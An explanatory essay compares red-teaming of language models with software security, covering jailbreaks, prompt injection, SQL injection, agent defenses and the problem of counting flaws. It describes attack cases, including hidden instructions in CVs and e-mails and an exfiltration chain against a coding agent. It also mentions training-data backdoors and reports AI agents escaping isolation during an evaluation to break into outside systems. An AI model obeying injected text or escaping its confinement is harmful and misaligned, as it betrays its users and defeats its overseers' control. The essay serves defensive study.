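# Red-teaming language models compared with software security: failure surface, skill and coverage

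## What red-teaming means in software security and for language models

Red-teaming is the practice of deliberately attacking a system, in the interest of its owner or the public, to find its failures before someone else does. Armed forces used it first, and computer security adopted it from them. Since about 2022, the companies that build large language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) have used the same word for trying to make those models misbehave. The two activities are less alike than the shared name suggests, because a security red team usually has to break into a system, while much of what is called red-teaming in AI consists of typing sentences into a chat window and reading the replies.

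### Four ways to test software

A penetration test is a commissioned break-in with a limited scope. The *penetration testing* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes evaluators who mimic real attacks to find ways around the security features of an application, system or network. Most tests look for combinations of weaknesses. For example, testers given two weeks with a bank's customer website might find that the password-reset page reveals which e-mail addresses have accounts, and that the login page never locks anyone out after wrong guesses. Neither flaw is much use alone, but together they may well let the testers into somebody's account.

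A red-team exercise imitates a particular adversary and tests the people defending a system as well as the system itself. In 2023 CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, ran one against a federal agency without warning its network defenders. Playing a nation-state attacker, the team got in through an unpatched web server and, separately, through phishing (tricking an employee with a deceptive message). It then found a file of passwords for privileged accounts, took over the whole Windows network and crossed into a partner organization. The defenders noticed none of this during the first phase. CISA then spent three months working with them on what had gone wrong.

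An exercise like that is based on a threat model, which is a description of who attacks, what they want, what access they have and how much they can spend. The exercise is also an example of a campaign, a complete red-teaming effort in which later attempts build on earlier ones.

Two more recent exercises show that imitating an attacker can test how well an organization detects and responds to a breach, as well as whether it can be breached. *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini, 2026) reports that CISA attacked two organizations at the same time and took full control of both networks. One security team isolated affected machines within minutes, while the other learned of the breach from CISA afterwards. The red teams had used nearly identical methods on both, according to WaterISAC's *CISA's Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope*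 (2026).

Fuzzing tests software without imitating an attacker. A program called a fuzzer generates huge numbers of inputs, many of them malformed, feeds them to the target and records which ones make it crash or misbehave. Google's *OSS-Fuzz* (2017) post reports that five months after the company launched its fuzzing project for open-source software, the project was processing 10 trillion test inputs a day. It had found over 1,000 bugs, 264 of them potential security vulnerabilities, across 47 software projects.

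A bug bounty invites outsiders to look for security flaws and pays them for what they find. The US government's first, Hack the Pentagon, ran for three and a half weeks in 2016 and covered five public military websites. The Department of Defense's *"Hack the Pentagon" Fact Sheet* (2016) reports that 1,410 people took part and that the first report arrived after 13 minutes. Of the 1,189 reports submitted, 138 described valid, unique flaws. That is fewer than one in eight, so sorting reports is a large part of the work in any open contest. According to *Identifying Security Vulnerabilities in Department of Defense Websites*, by the US Digital Service (USDS), earlier penetration tests had missed all 138 flaws. The program cost $150,000. The department estimated that an outside firm would have charged over $1 million for a comparable audit, though this figure deserves some caution because it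 is the department's own.

### What a language model adds

A language model is a program that continues text. At each step it computes the probability of each possible next word fragment, picks one, appends it and repeats. The text it starts from is the prompt. A company that builds a product on a model usually puts its own instructions, called the system prompt, before the user's text. One example in NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (2025) is a line telling the model that it is a helpful financial assistant.

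The picking is normally partly random, which is why people say that a model's output is sampled. The same prompt can produce a harmless reply on one try and a harmful one on the next. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), an early study from the AI company Anthropic, used an interface that showed the tester two replies at every turn, giving them two chances to catch a harmful one.

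Developers use several safeguards to prevent harmful outputs. The most basic is refusal training. After a model has learned general patterns from internet text, its developer trains it further on sample answers and human preferences so that it declines certain requests. This training curbs harmful outputs without necessarily removing the model's ability to produce them, and NIST warns that attackers can target it to restore harmful capabilities. Getting a model to show a behaviour it is capable of is called elicitation.

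Filters are separate programs that inspect the prompt before it reaches the model or the reply before it reaches the user. Ganguli and colleagues tested a method similar to an output filter, in which the model wrote sixteen replies, a second model ranked them by harmfulness, and the tester saw only the two least harmful. Of the four types of model in the study, this one was the hardest to attack at every size, though the researchers note that it tended to be harmless by being evasive. The term "safeguards" covers these defenses, along with monitoring of how people use the service and controls on their accounts.

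An agent runs a language model in a loop. Software turns the model's output into an action, such as a web search, a command or a change to a file, and puts the result back into the prompt for the next step. A failure that would only produce a bad sentence in a chatbot can delete a file or send a message in an agent.

Two common attacks on language models are jailbreaks and universal jailbreaks. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a request its safeguards should refuse. For example, someone might place the forbidden request in a fictional scene so that the model treats it as storytelling. A universal jailbreak is one method that works for most harmful requests in a domain, such as most questions about making biological weapons. Each study sets its own threshold for "most". Developers worry more about universal jailbreaks because an attacker who has one doesn't need to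 find a new method for each question.

In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. An assistant that summarizes a person's e-mail might open a message containing a line that tells it to forward the inbox elsewhere. The user here is the victim, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. NIST traces the weakness to the fact that a language model receives instructions and data through one channel, and compares it to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form ends up running as a database command. (NIST itself uses "prompt injection" more widely, to include overrides typed by the user, and calls the hidden kind "indirect". The narrower sense is the more useful one for comparing attacks, because it keeps the two kinds of attacker apart.)

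### From war games to chatbots

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the "red" in red-teaming to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. During the Cold War the RAND Corporation, a US think tank, ran simulations in which red stood for the Soviet Union. In the 1980s the National Security Agency set up red teams to probe the security of classified computer systems. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the practice spread through US agencies, and security testers moved from isolated penetration tests to exercises that also covered buildings and staff.

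Researchers began applying the term "red-teaming" to language models shortly before most people had heard of such models. The 2022 Anthropic study cites earlier work that used one language model to attack another. Its red team consisted of 324 crowdworkers, whom the researchers asked to hold open-ended conversations with an AI assistant and "make the AI behave badly". They produced 38,961 attacks. The researchers deliberately left "harmful" undefined and let the workers decide which replies were harmful. This differed from the Pentagon's bounty, where staff could check whether a reported hole existed. Attacks on language models need a judge, meaning a person, rule or model that decides from each reply whether the attack succeeded.

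ChatGPT came out in November 2022. By August 2023, thousands of people were lining up to attack chatbots at the hacker conference DEF CON, in a contest the White House co-hosted, and later that year a US executive order mentioned red-teaming eight times. Machines now write many of the prompts that people used to type. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which one model writes attacks, a second is the target, and a third acts as judge.

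### What counts as AI red-teaming

People have disputed almost from the start whether all this should be called red-teaming. After the DEF CON contest, CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, pointed out that a red-teamer in security emulates an actual attack by trying to break in or do simulated damage. Attacking a chatbot with prompts may involve no hacking, and CSET reported that some experts consider it closer to boundary testing or stress testing, where an engineer pushes software to the edge of its intended range to see what fails. Using the term only for prompt attacks also favours safety (harm from misuse or malfunction) over security (defence against malicious actors), because a team that only writes prompts will not discover that someone can steal the model.

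This seems right as a description. The CISA exercise had a specified adversary with a goal, and defenders who might or might not notice the attack. A crowdworker coaxing insults out of a chatbot has neither. The coaxing can still be useful, since stress tests find real faults, but it gives little idea of how a determined attacker would fare against the whole product.

Majumdar and colleagues go further, arguing that red-teaming began as a critical-thinking exercise to challenge a plan before anyone carried it out, and that AI companies have narrowed it to hunting for flaws in single models they have already built. They say this neglects the other software, the users and the organization that runs the model. They would keep model-level testing and add system-level red-teaming across seven stages of a product's life, from inception to retirement. At inception, the red team would ask whether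 the problem needs AI.

The complaint about narrowness has support elsewhere. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) finds that current practice tends to cover risks that are easy to measure, that match regulatory requirements or that have already caused a public controversy. The proposed cure is harder to accept whole. A red team with a brief to question everything from business motives to retirement plans has no obvious point at which it has finished, and its results would be very hard to compare with anyone else's. The narrowing was never complete, either. CSET noted in 2023 that Google's red team also tried to steal models and to plant hidden triggers in them. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls for red teams that attack AI laboratories with insider credentials and physical access to the buildings, which is red-teaming in the old sense with a new target. (One position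 paper, *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025), would treat the AI kind as a specialized branch of the security kind.)

Official definitions have not settled what red-teaming means for AI. The 2023 executive order called it "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", and its list of flaws included discriminatory outputs and "limitations". Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, objected that this leaves open which risks the exercise should catch, who should take part and what should happen to the findings. They compared six public cases and found no consensus on scope, structure or criteria for success. Practitioners also define red-teaming differently. In interviews for *Organization Matters* (2025), staff at outsourcing firms described adversarial simulation aimed at technical risks, while a risk manager described testing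 in advance to keep the AI from producing harmful content. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) notes that automated methods blur the line between red-teaming and safety benchmarking, in which a tester scores a model on a standard set of tasks.

Red-teaming practice remained inconsistent after two more years of work. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated, and found that the instructions to attackers varied along thirteen dimensions. Some named a single risk area, while others asked for any bad behaviour. Since instructions limit which harms an exercise can reveal, two teams can both report that they red-teamed the same model even though their tests had almost nothing in common.

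The label "red-teaming" is therefore not very informative by itself, and a comparison with software security has to examine the work it describes. One question is how the failure surfaces differ. A failure surface is the whole set of inputs and conditions that can make a system do what it should not. Another question is who can find the failures and what resources they need. The answer depends heavily on low-skill elicitation, which means drawing out failures by ordinary prompting, without code, access to the model's internals or security training.

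The third question is how to tell what a campaign has covered. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes the main aim of AI red-teaming as viewing a system's entire "harm surface", and calls this principle coverage. Coverage can be measured as the share of a stated set of harms, techniques, inputs or system parts that a campaign has tested. Developers describe their testing in a system card, a document released with a model, and often give an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts or attack goals that the judge counted as successes. Sometimes they report a null result, a test or campaign that found no failure. A null result can mean that the model is robust or that nobody tried an attack that would have worked.

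## How the ways a language model can fail differ from those of a program

In *AI Red Teaming*, a post for CISA, Jonathan Spring and Divjot Singh Bawa argue that testing AI is one branch of testing software. They accept that the tools differ, but say that ordinary programs have always posed safety risks, behaved unreliably and involved chance. Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026) disagree in *Can Open Be Too Open?*. They examined the belief that publishing everything about a language model makes it more secure, as publishing source code is supposed to do for a program, and found that the analogy fails in several ways. Which position is closer to the truth depends on the property in question.

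### Inputs

Most programs accept input in a fixed format. A web server takes requests that follow a protocol, and a database takes commands that follow a grammar. A parser, the part of the program that checks input against these rules, rejects whatever doesn't fit. A language model accepts any text, and often images, without such a check, and its reply depends on the whole conversation so far.

Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, put the number of possible 50-token inputs at about 10²⁵⁰. (A token is a word fragment, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 100,000⁵⁰ possible sequences.) An input space this large does not by itself rule out thorough testing. A file of 104 bytes has about as many possible values, and fuzzers routinely test programs that read much larger files. Modern fuzzers can do this because they track which parts of the code each input reaches and keep the inputs that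 reach new parts. A language model runs essentially the same arithmetic on every prompt, so a tester gets no comparable signal.

A more useful count is the number of ways to make a single harmful request. Suppose a tester has 20 techniques, such as fictional framing or unusual formatting, and uses one, two or three at a time. That gives 1,350 combinations, or 67,500 across 50 languages. If the conversation has three turns and the tester chooses the techniques and language independently at each turn, there are 67,500³, or about 300 trillion, possible conversations. Google's fuzzing project, at its 2017 rate of 10 trillion inputs a day, would run that many tests in a month. At a tenth of a cent per conversation, the same number of tests on a language model would cost $300 billion. These figures are illustrative but not extravagant, and they include only one wording of each technique and one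 reply to each prompt.

Languages belong in the count because they affect whether a jailbreak succeeds. Zingg and colleagues cite several studies in which jailbreaks succeeded more often in languages that are rare in the training data. This is probably because the model has learned enough of the language to answer a request but not enough to classify it as harmful.

Working attacks have a lot in common, so the tester's position is less hopeless than one might think from the figure of 300 trillion. Damianakis and Psounis collected 444,498 distinct attack instructions from twenty public datasets and sorted thousands of them by how they work on the model. Like NIST, they count overrides typed by the user as prompt injection. They propose six classes, based on whether an attack alters the instruction itself, its apparent source, how easily a filter can read it, the reason for complying, the situation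 or role it sets up, or the form of the reply. Most attacks combined several techniques from only a few classes.

Software security has similar catalogs of weakness types, so a red team in either field can plan its work by class. Damianakis and Psounis acknowledge that their six classes are still a hypothesis. They also found that attackers in one competition favored classes that common benchmarks undersample, so a tester who relies on those benchmarks will miss some of what attackers do.

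### What counts as a failure

A program has clearly failed when it crashes or reads memory it isn't permitted to access. For less obvious cases, security has a working definition from CVE, the public catalog of software vulnerabilities, which defines a vulnerability as an exploitable weakness that harms the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the affected component.

A jailbreak fits this definition badly. A chatbot that explains how to make a weapon keeps running and leaks none of its owner's secrets, and the people it endangers may never have used it. Zingg and colleagues point out that this changes the usual incentive to fix flaws. A company running vulnerable software wants it fixed because the company could be a victim, whereas someone running a model to misuse it has good reason to keep the flaw.

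Harm also depends on context. A nurse and a person in despair may type the same question about the dangerous dose of a common painkiller, which is reasonable for the nurse to ask but worrying from the person in despair. In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) proposed a broader term, "flaw", for unexpected behaviour outside a model's stated intent and scope. The term helps only as far as the developer has stated the intent, and Cattell and colleagues concede that intent is hard to specify and test.

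They also note that people expect machine-learning systems to make some mistakes. A report that a spam filter missed one message is therefore nearly worthless, while a report of an easy way around the filter is valuable. At the other extreme, a developer would not accept some outputs even once. Somebody has to decide where each failure falls between these extremes.

Some software failures are less clear-cut than the crash example, however. Spring and Bawa cite automated braking, where engineers must choose a margin of safety for slick roads and unexpected pedestrians. The password-reset page that reveals which e-mail addresses have accounts works as its programmer intended, so somebody had to judge that the intention was a mistake.

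Language models can fail in clear-cut ways once they have tools. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, distinguish a chatbot that says something harmful (a content failure) from an agent that does something harmful (an authorization failure). If an agent sends a customer's records to a stranger, anyone can check that it broke a rule. The difference from software is therefore greatest for plain chatbots and shrinks as developers connect models to other systems.

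### Repeatability

Suppose a prompt produces a harmful reply once in a hundred tries. A tester who runs it once has a 99% chance of missing the failure. The chance of at least one failure in n independent tries is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 10% for ten tries and 63% for a hundred. It takes 299 tries to reach 95%. If a million users each send that prompt once, the service will produce about 10,000 harmful replies.

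Real attacks don't follow this formula exactly. Narisetty and colleagues quote Anthropic's figures for prompt injection in coding tasks against Claude Opus 4.5, a model since superseded. An adaptive attack tool succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been about 38% with ten attempts and 99% with a hundred. Most likely, some situations were easy to attack and others very hard, so repeated attempts soon succeeded in the easy ones but succeeded much more slowly in the rest.

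Spring and Bawa answer that software can be erratic too. In the 1980s, software flaws in the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, led to several deaths. The fault was a race condition, in which the outcome depends on the order in which operations happen to run. Such faults are often hard to reproduce and can be hard to trace to a line of code.

This is a good answer, but they weaken it by calling all software "fundamentally probabilistic". In support they cite Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation that rules out any single method for deciding a non-trivial question about the behaviour of every possible program. The theorem doesn't make programs random, and engineers can still prove things about a particular program.

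An engineer who finds the order of operations that causes a race condition can force that order, and the failure then happens every time. A developer can likewise fix the random choices a model makes in sampling, so that a prompt gets more or less the same reply on each run, but this shows only one of the possible replies, and users will get the others. Testers of a hosted model may not even be able to return to the same system because, as Cattell and colleagues observe, users often can't tell which version they are using.

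### Where the fault lies

A tester can usually trace a software failure to a place in the code. Most security patches change only a few lines, according to research that Zingg and colleagues cite. A language model's behaviour comes from its weights, the many numbers that training adjusts, and nobody can yet tell what a model will do by inspecting them. This makes faults hard to fix, and it means a red team can show that a model gives a harmful answer without being able to say what in the model produced it or which other prompts would do the same.

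A failure may also originate in the training data. An attacker who posts material on websites that developers collect for training can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears when the prompt contains a particular trigger. A few documents can be enough. Software components can also be tampered with, but anyone can check some programs by rebuilding them from their published source code and comparing the result bit by bit with the distributed version. This check is impractical for a language model because training it twice on the same data generally gives different weights, and few organizations could afford to retrain it.

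How opaque a system is depends partly on who is examining it. Security testers often attack programs whose source code they can't see, and bugs in readable code can go unnoticed for years. In those cases, the vendor can still search the source for the faulty line. The developer of a language model has the weights, the training data and the logs, but can explain a given answer only somewhat better than an outsider can.

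### SQL injection and prompt injection

The separation of instructions from data is where the two kinds of system differ most sharply, and SQL injection shows why. Many websites keep their records in a database and query it in a language called SQL. Suppose a site looks up an account by the name that a visitor types. A carelessly written program builds the command by pasting the name between two quotation marks:

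`SELECT * FROM accounts WHERE name = '` + typed name + `'`

If the visitor types Maria, the database returns Maria's record. The database receives the whole command as one string, and nothing in it marks which characters the programmer wrote. A visitor who types a quotation mark ends the name early, and the database then parses whatever follows as part of the command. If the visitor adds a condition that is always true, the database can return every account on the site.

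A parameterized query, also called a prepared statement, prevents this by sending the command and the name separately:

`SELECT * FROM accounts WHERE name = ?`

The database first parses this line, which settles what the command will do, and only then uses the typed name as the value for the question mark. It treats a quotation mark in the name as an ordinary character, so it looks for an account with that name and finds none. The method works for every input, including those no attacker has thought of yet, because it doesn't have to recognize an attack.

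In one example of prompt injection, a recruitment system instructs a language model to score each candidate's CV against the requirements of a job, and one candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it. The example comes from *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which David C, a technical director at the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), published in December 2025. The developer would like an equivalent of SQL's question-mark placeholder, to tell the model that everything in a certain slot is a CV and never an instruction. Measures such as enclosing the CV in tags or training the model to give priority to the developer's text lower the attacker's chances. But David C writes that the model is only ever predicting the next token. The tags are tokens like any others, and no parser settles what the model will do before it reads the CV.

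He concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, and suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that with a language model they should assume the confusion will persist and limit the damage it can do. He is worried partly because of what happened with SQL injection. People first described it in the 1990s, but attacks peaked around 2010, after websites everywhere had come to depend on databases, and it took a decade of breaches to bring in better defaults.

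Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to turn this kind of pessimism into a theorem. A model first converts each token into a list of numbers, and the word "you" gets the same list whether the developer or an attacker wrote it. At each later step, the model computes a weighted sum over all the tokens it can draw on, so that trusted and untrusted text contribute to the same total. Pant and colleagues then ask how well anything could recover the origin of a piece of text from these internal numbers. If both origins are equally common, the lowest achievable error rate is

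½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two kinds of text produce identical distributions of numbers and 1 if the distributions never overlap. Any overlap means some errors, and they conclude that no defense inside such a model can guarantee perfect prevention.

The formula is standard, but the conclusion depends on the overlap between the two kinds of text. The paper proves this overlap for the first step, since the two kinds share words, but assumes it for the later steps, where the model makes its decisions. It also shows only that one specific property is out of reach: that a model's decisions depend on the meaning of untrusted text and never on its encoding. A hidden line in plain English changes the meaning of the CV, so it is not clear that the theorem covers the most ordinary kind of prompt injection. The paper explains well why a guarantee is hard to obtain,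 but it doesn't establish how often a well-trained model will fail.

Other researchers accept the facts but dispute the framing. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) presents prompt injection as a later stage of the classical injection flaws. In both, data ends up acting as an instruction, but the older attacks exploit syntax while prompt injection exploits meaning. Narisetty and colleagues list buffer overflows, SQL injection, cross-site scripting (planting code in a web page that other people's browsers then run) and prompt injection in a table with the fix for each, and mark the fix for prompt injection as "open". They conclude that changing the structure solved the earlier problems and recognizing malicious input never did. They also agree with the NCSC that natural language lacks the grammar that made this change possible for SQL. The disagreement is therefore largely about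 whether to call prompt injection a new kind of flaw or an old kind without a known fix.

### Putting the boundary outside the model

Even if a model can't keep instructions and data apart, ordinary software around it can still control what it does. CaMeL, designed by researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, labels each piece of data with where it came from and who may read it. A conventional program checks the labels before the agent uses a tool. According to figures collected by Narisetty and colleagues, an agent with CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test while under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. CaMeL blocked every injection of the kinds it was designed to stop, but the agent used nearly three times as many tokens.

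Such results call for some caution, because researchers mostly obtained them with fixed sets of attacks that predated the defense. Defenses inside the model once looked just as good, until other researchers designed attacks specifically against twelve of them and broke most of them more than 90% of the time.

Narisetty and colleagues therefore ran a tailored attack on Progent, another external defense, which checks every tool call against a list of permissions. Progent had cut the success rate of standard attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the tailored attack did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. This result is encouraging but weak evidence, since they tested one small model with one hand-written attack template.

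David C reports a simpler rule, from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An assistant reading e-mail from strangers would lose access to any tool that a stranger shouldn't have.

External checks can stop a CV from making an agent send e-mail or open files, but they can't stop text in the CV from raising its score in the recruitment system, because the score is supposed to depend on what the CV says. A parameterized query prevents SQL injection because the database never needs to interpret the customer's name, but the recruiter uses the model to interpret the CV.

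*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes a further difficulty with agents. Nobody wants a database to run commands found in a name field, but people often want an agent to follow instructions it finds while working, such as the setup steps in a software manual. Strictly separating instructions from data would block those instructions too. The agent needs a reliable way to decide which new instructions it may follow, and no such method exists yet.

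Some researchers still hope to build the separation into the model. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists typed regions of the prompt, blocks of data that the model can't execute, and attention mechanisms that track where text came from, all of which are still research directions.

### Does AI red-teaming belong to security?

In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Anusha Sinha, Keltin Grimes and colleagues make the best-known case for merging the two fields. A chatbot or a self-driving car consists of one or more models inside many layers of ordinary software, and attackers will take the easiest way in, whichever layer it is in. The paper's writers consider imitating a real attacker the defining feature of red-teaming, and a team that tests only the model or only the software doesn't do that. They add that people in security have spent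 decades working out rules of engagement, threat models and procedures for reporting flaws, and that AI testers would waste effort by inventing their own.

They don't claim that AI is just more software. They name three properties that set it apart:

- **Domain.** AI does best in areas where ordinary programs struggle, such as recognizing objects or translating text, and each area needs its own testing tools. Autonomous vehicles, for instance, needed simulators for collisions.
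- **Emergence.** Models succeed and fail in ways that people don't predict, sometimes only in rare situations. Common software vulnerabilities tend to come from isolated mistakes, such as forgetting to check an input.
- **Opacity.** When a model fails, it is often hard to find out why.

The difference that matters most is emergence, meaning that a language model can fail even though nobody made a mistake in building it. Security teams already work in domains as different as banking and medical devices, and on programs whose internals they can't see. They have less practice with this kind of failure.

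Some people argue that language models and conventional programs differ in kind and that each needs testers who specialize in its problems. They want separate centers for reporting AI flaws and separate bug bounties with their own rules. They also fear that fitting AI into cybersecurity's existing framework will impose the wrong structure while the technology is changing fast. Sinha and colleagues reply that the vulnerabilities don't differ in kind even if the systems do, because attackers don't distinguish between AI problems and software problems.

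The attacker's indifference is a good reason to put both kinds of expertise on one team, but it isn't evidence that the failures are alike, and the paper's own list suggests that they aren't. The reply also assumes that the attacker wants to get into a system. Someone who wants dangerous instructions from a chatbot has no system to get into, because the model's answer is what they want.

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) asks when designers should treat a model as a program and when as a human who makes mistakes. The comparison with humans gives a stronger argument for merging language-model red-teaming with software security, because security red teams have always tested humans. When CISA's team used phishing to get into a federal agency, it exploited employees, who read free text without a parser and sometimes obey a stranger. Prompt injection resembles phishing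 in these respects more than it resembles SQL injection. Organizations assume that some phishing attempts will succeed and limit what the victim's account can do, and the NCSC recommends a similar approach to prompt injection. However, an attacker can often rehearse thousands of times on an identical copy of a model, which is impossible with an employee.

### Models inside ordinary software

*Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,888 published vulnerabilities in 230 open-source components for building AI applications. Five researchers read the records and worked out how an attacker would exploit each flaw. They classed 2,772 as unrelated to language models. Another 75 had some connection, but an attacker could exploit them without the model doing anything. Exploiting the remaining 41, or 1.4%, required the model to play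 a part.

The 1.4% shows that AI products are full of ordinary bugs, but it doesn't measure how often the model itself is the weak point. Vulnerability databases record flaws in software, and people don't normally file an entry when a chatbot gives a harmful answer. A team that only wrote prompts would have missed nearly everything on the list, but because the list is skewed, this is weaker support for Sinha and colleagues than it seems.

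About two-thirds of the 41 belong to old classes of injection and code execution, including SQL injection, and just over half carry the highest severity rating. Typically, the attacker's text reaches the model, the model writes code or a query, and another part of the program runs it without checking it.

*From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) describes a case that combines the two injection attacks. A chatbot answers questions about a company's data by writing SQL. A visitor asks in plain language for something harmful, the model translates the request into a valid command, and the application runs it. A parameterized query doesn't prevent this, because it protects a fixed command from a hostile value, and here the model writes the command. The chatbot's database account had permission to read every table and run any kind of statement. Restricting those permissions, an older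 precaution, would have contained the damage.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, that likewise depended on two faults. First, someone could hide an instruction in a code file that made the agent read secret keys from the user's machine. Second, although the agent had to ask a human before running many commands that contact unknown addresses, its designers had exempted a simple network diagnostic command, and the agent could send the keys out inside the address lookup that this command triggers. Prompt specialists would have found the first fault and network specialists the second. The paper analyzes eleven attacks on agents, including this one, and finds that in each, information flowed somewhere that a sound design would not have let it go.

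Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) studied four widely used open-source agents in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* and reached a similar judgement. They concluded that established operating-system techniques would mitigate many of the vulnerabilities, but that some of the agents' capabilities remain insecure by design.

So the proposal to merge the teams makes good sense for systems of this sort, but the claim that the vulnerabilities are the same in kind holds only for the software half of each attack.

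The hardest case for either tradition is one with no outside attacker. Sinha and colleagues wrote in 2025 that misaligned systems, which act on their own in ways their developers didn't intend, seemed to pose very little risk or to misbehave only in artificial scenarios. But in July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing an internal evaluation got around their isolation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as well as some of OpenAI's own. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats the model as a possible attacker of the software that confines it, much as an operating system must withstand any request from a hostile program. This principle is decades old, but it is harder to apply to agents. An ordinary app's permissions can be fixed when someone installs it, while an agent's proper permissions depend on a task that its user describes in everyday language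 and may change halfway through.

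## What counts as one flaw, and what it means to fix it

A red team has to decide what counts as one finding before it can count its findings or work out what share of a system it has covered. Software security has a working procedure for deciding this, but language-model testing doesn't. Its testers have variously counted bad replies, prompts, techniques, and cases where a model doesn't behave as documented.

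### How software security counts flaws

The CVE list gives each publicly disclosed software flaw an identifier and a short record, which names at least one affected product and the type or cause of the flaw. Vendors, researchers and customers can use the identifier to confirm that they are discussing the same flaw. The list grew by 48,171 entries in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). Hundreds of organizations, many of them vendors, can assign identifiers, so they need common rules for what counts as one flaw. The current rules, the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), took effect on August 25, 2026.

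The main test for counting two flaws separately is whether engineers could fix one and leave the other. If a program writes past the end of its allotted memory, but only after a number has grown too large for its storage and wrapped around, the two faults count as one vulnerability. When it's unclear whether two issues can be fixed independently, they share an identifier. Products that contain the same faulty code also share one, while products with similar faults in separate code get one each.

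A companion list, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), names classes of flaw. SQL injection has a single CWE entry, and thousands of CVE entries are instances of it.

An engineer can check a patch for a CVE entry by turning the reported attack into a test, applying the patch and confirming that the attack no longer works. Speakers at a July 2026 forum on bugs found by AI asked people reporting flaws to send a demonstration of the attack, tests and, where possible, a proposed patch (CVE Program, 2026).

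### Why one bad reply is not one flaw

Suppose a chatbot refuses to explain how to break into a car but gives the explanation when the request is part of a short story. A tester could write a thousand such stories with different characters and settings. If they all work because refusal training carried over poorly to fiction, the tester has found only one weakness.

One prompt can also expose several weaknesses. For example, a prompt might change language halfway through and ask for the answer in an unusual format. It may get past both a filter that works poorly in one of the languages and a model that doesn't recognize a harmful request in that format. The tester can remove one element at a time to see which ones matter, but this doesn't settle whether the prompt revealed one flaw or two.

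Asking whether two flaws can be fixed independently doesn't settle whether they count as one either. Changing one line of code usually leaves most of a program as it was, whereas further training adjusts weights that the model uses for everything. Training against one jailbreak may stop another or bring back an old one, so whether two jailbreaks are independently fixable can depend on which examples the developer trains on.

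The same result can look very different depending on what counts as one flaw. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) mentions research by one of its authors that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. The jailbreaks were combinations of simple, publicly available techniques, so the result could be reported as hundreds of jailbreaks or as a much smaller number of techniques that the models handle badly.

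### The OLMo trial

The main attempt to use a different unit was Generative Red Team 2, held at DEF CON in August 2024. The large chatbot contest there in 2023 had focused on single prompts that drew bad replies from any of several models. The 2024 contest used one model and required statistical evidence (CSET, 2024). The model was OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, with a separate filter model called WildGuard.

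Participants had to show that OLMo departed systematically from its model card, a document describing what a model is for and how well it performs. This applied the definition of a flaw that Cattell and colleagues had proposed. McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, several of whom were on the panel, report in *To Err is AI* (2024) that the card made deliberately lofty claims to give participants plenty to attack.

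One claim was that the model would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about members of minority groups. Suppose it refuses exactly 95%. Someone who asks 20 such questions has a 64% chance of getting at least one bad answer, so a single bad answer is hardly evidence against the claim. Five bad answers out of 20 would be good evidence, since five or more would occur by chance in only about one in 400 sets of 20 questions. This calculation assumes that the tester didn't pick questions already known to produce bad answers. The event's software logged every prompt and reply, which made it harder to report only the failures.

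A panel from the Allen Institute and its safety partner, UL Research Institutes, judged each report on whether the problem was important, whether the evidence supported it and whether it contradicted the model card. Over two days, 495 participants produced 200 reports and earned $7,400 of a $10,000 prize pool.

The panel sent most reports back at the first stage of review. The most common reason was that the participant showed one example of a known kind of failure, without evidence that it was systematic. The panel responded on the first day by offering $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for a systematic failure. Participants could then mass-produce jailbreaks for $50 each, so by the end of that day the panel had stopped paying the smaller bounty for them. Even if the whole $7,400 had gone to $500 bounties, only 14 of the 200 reports could have earned one.

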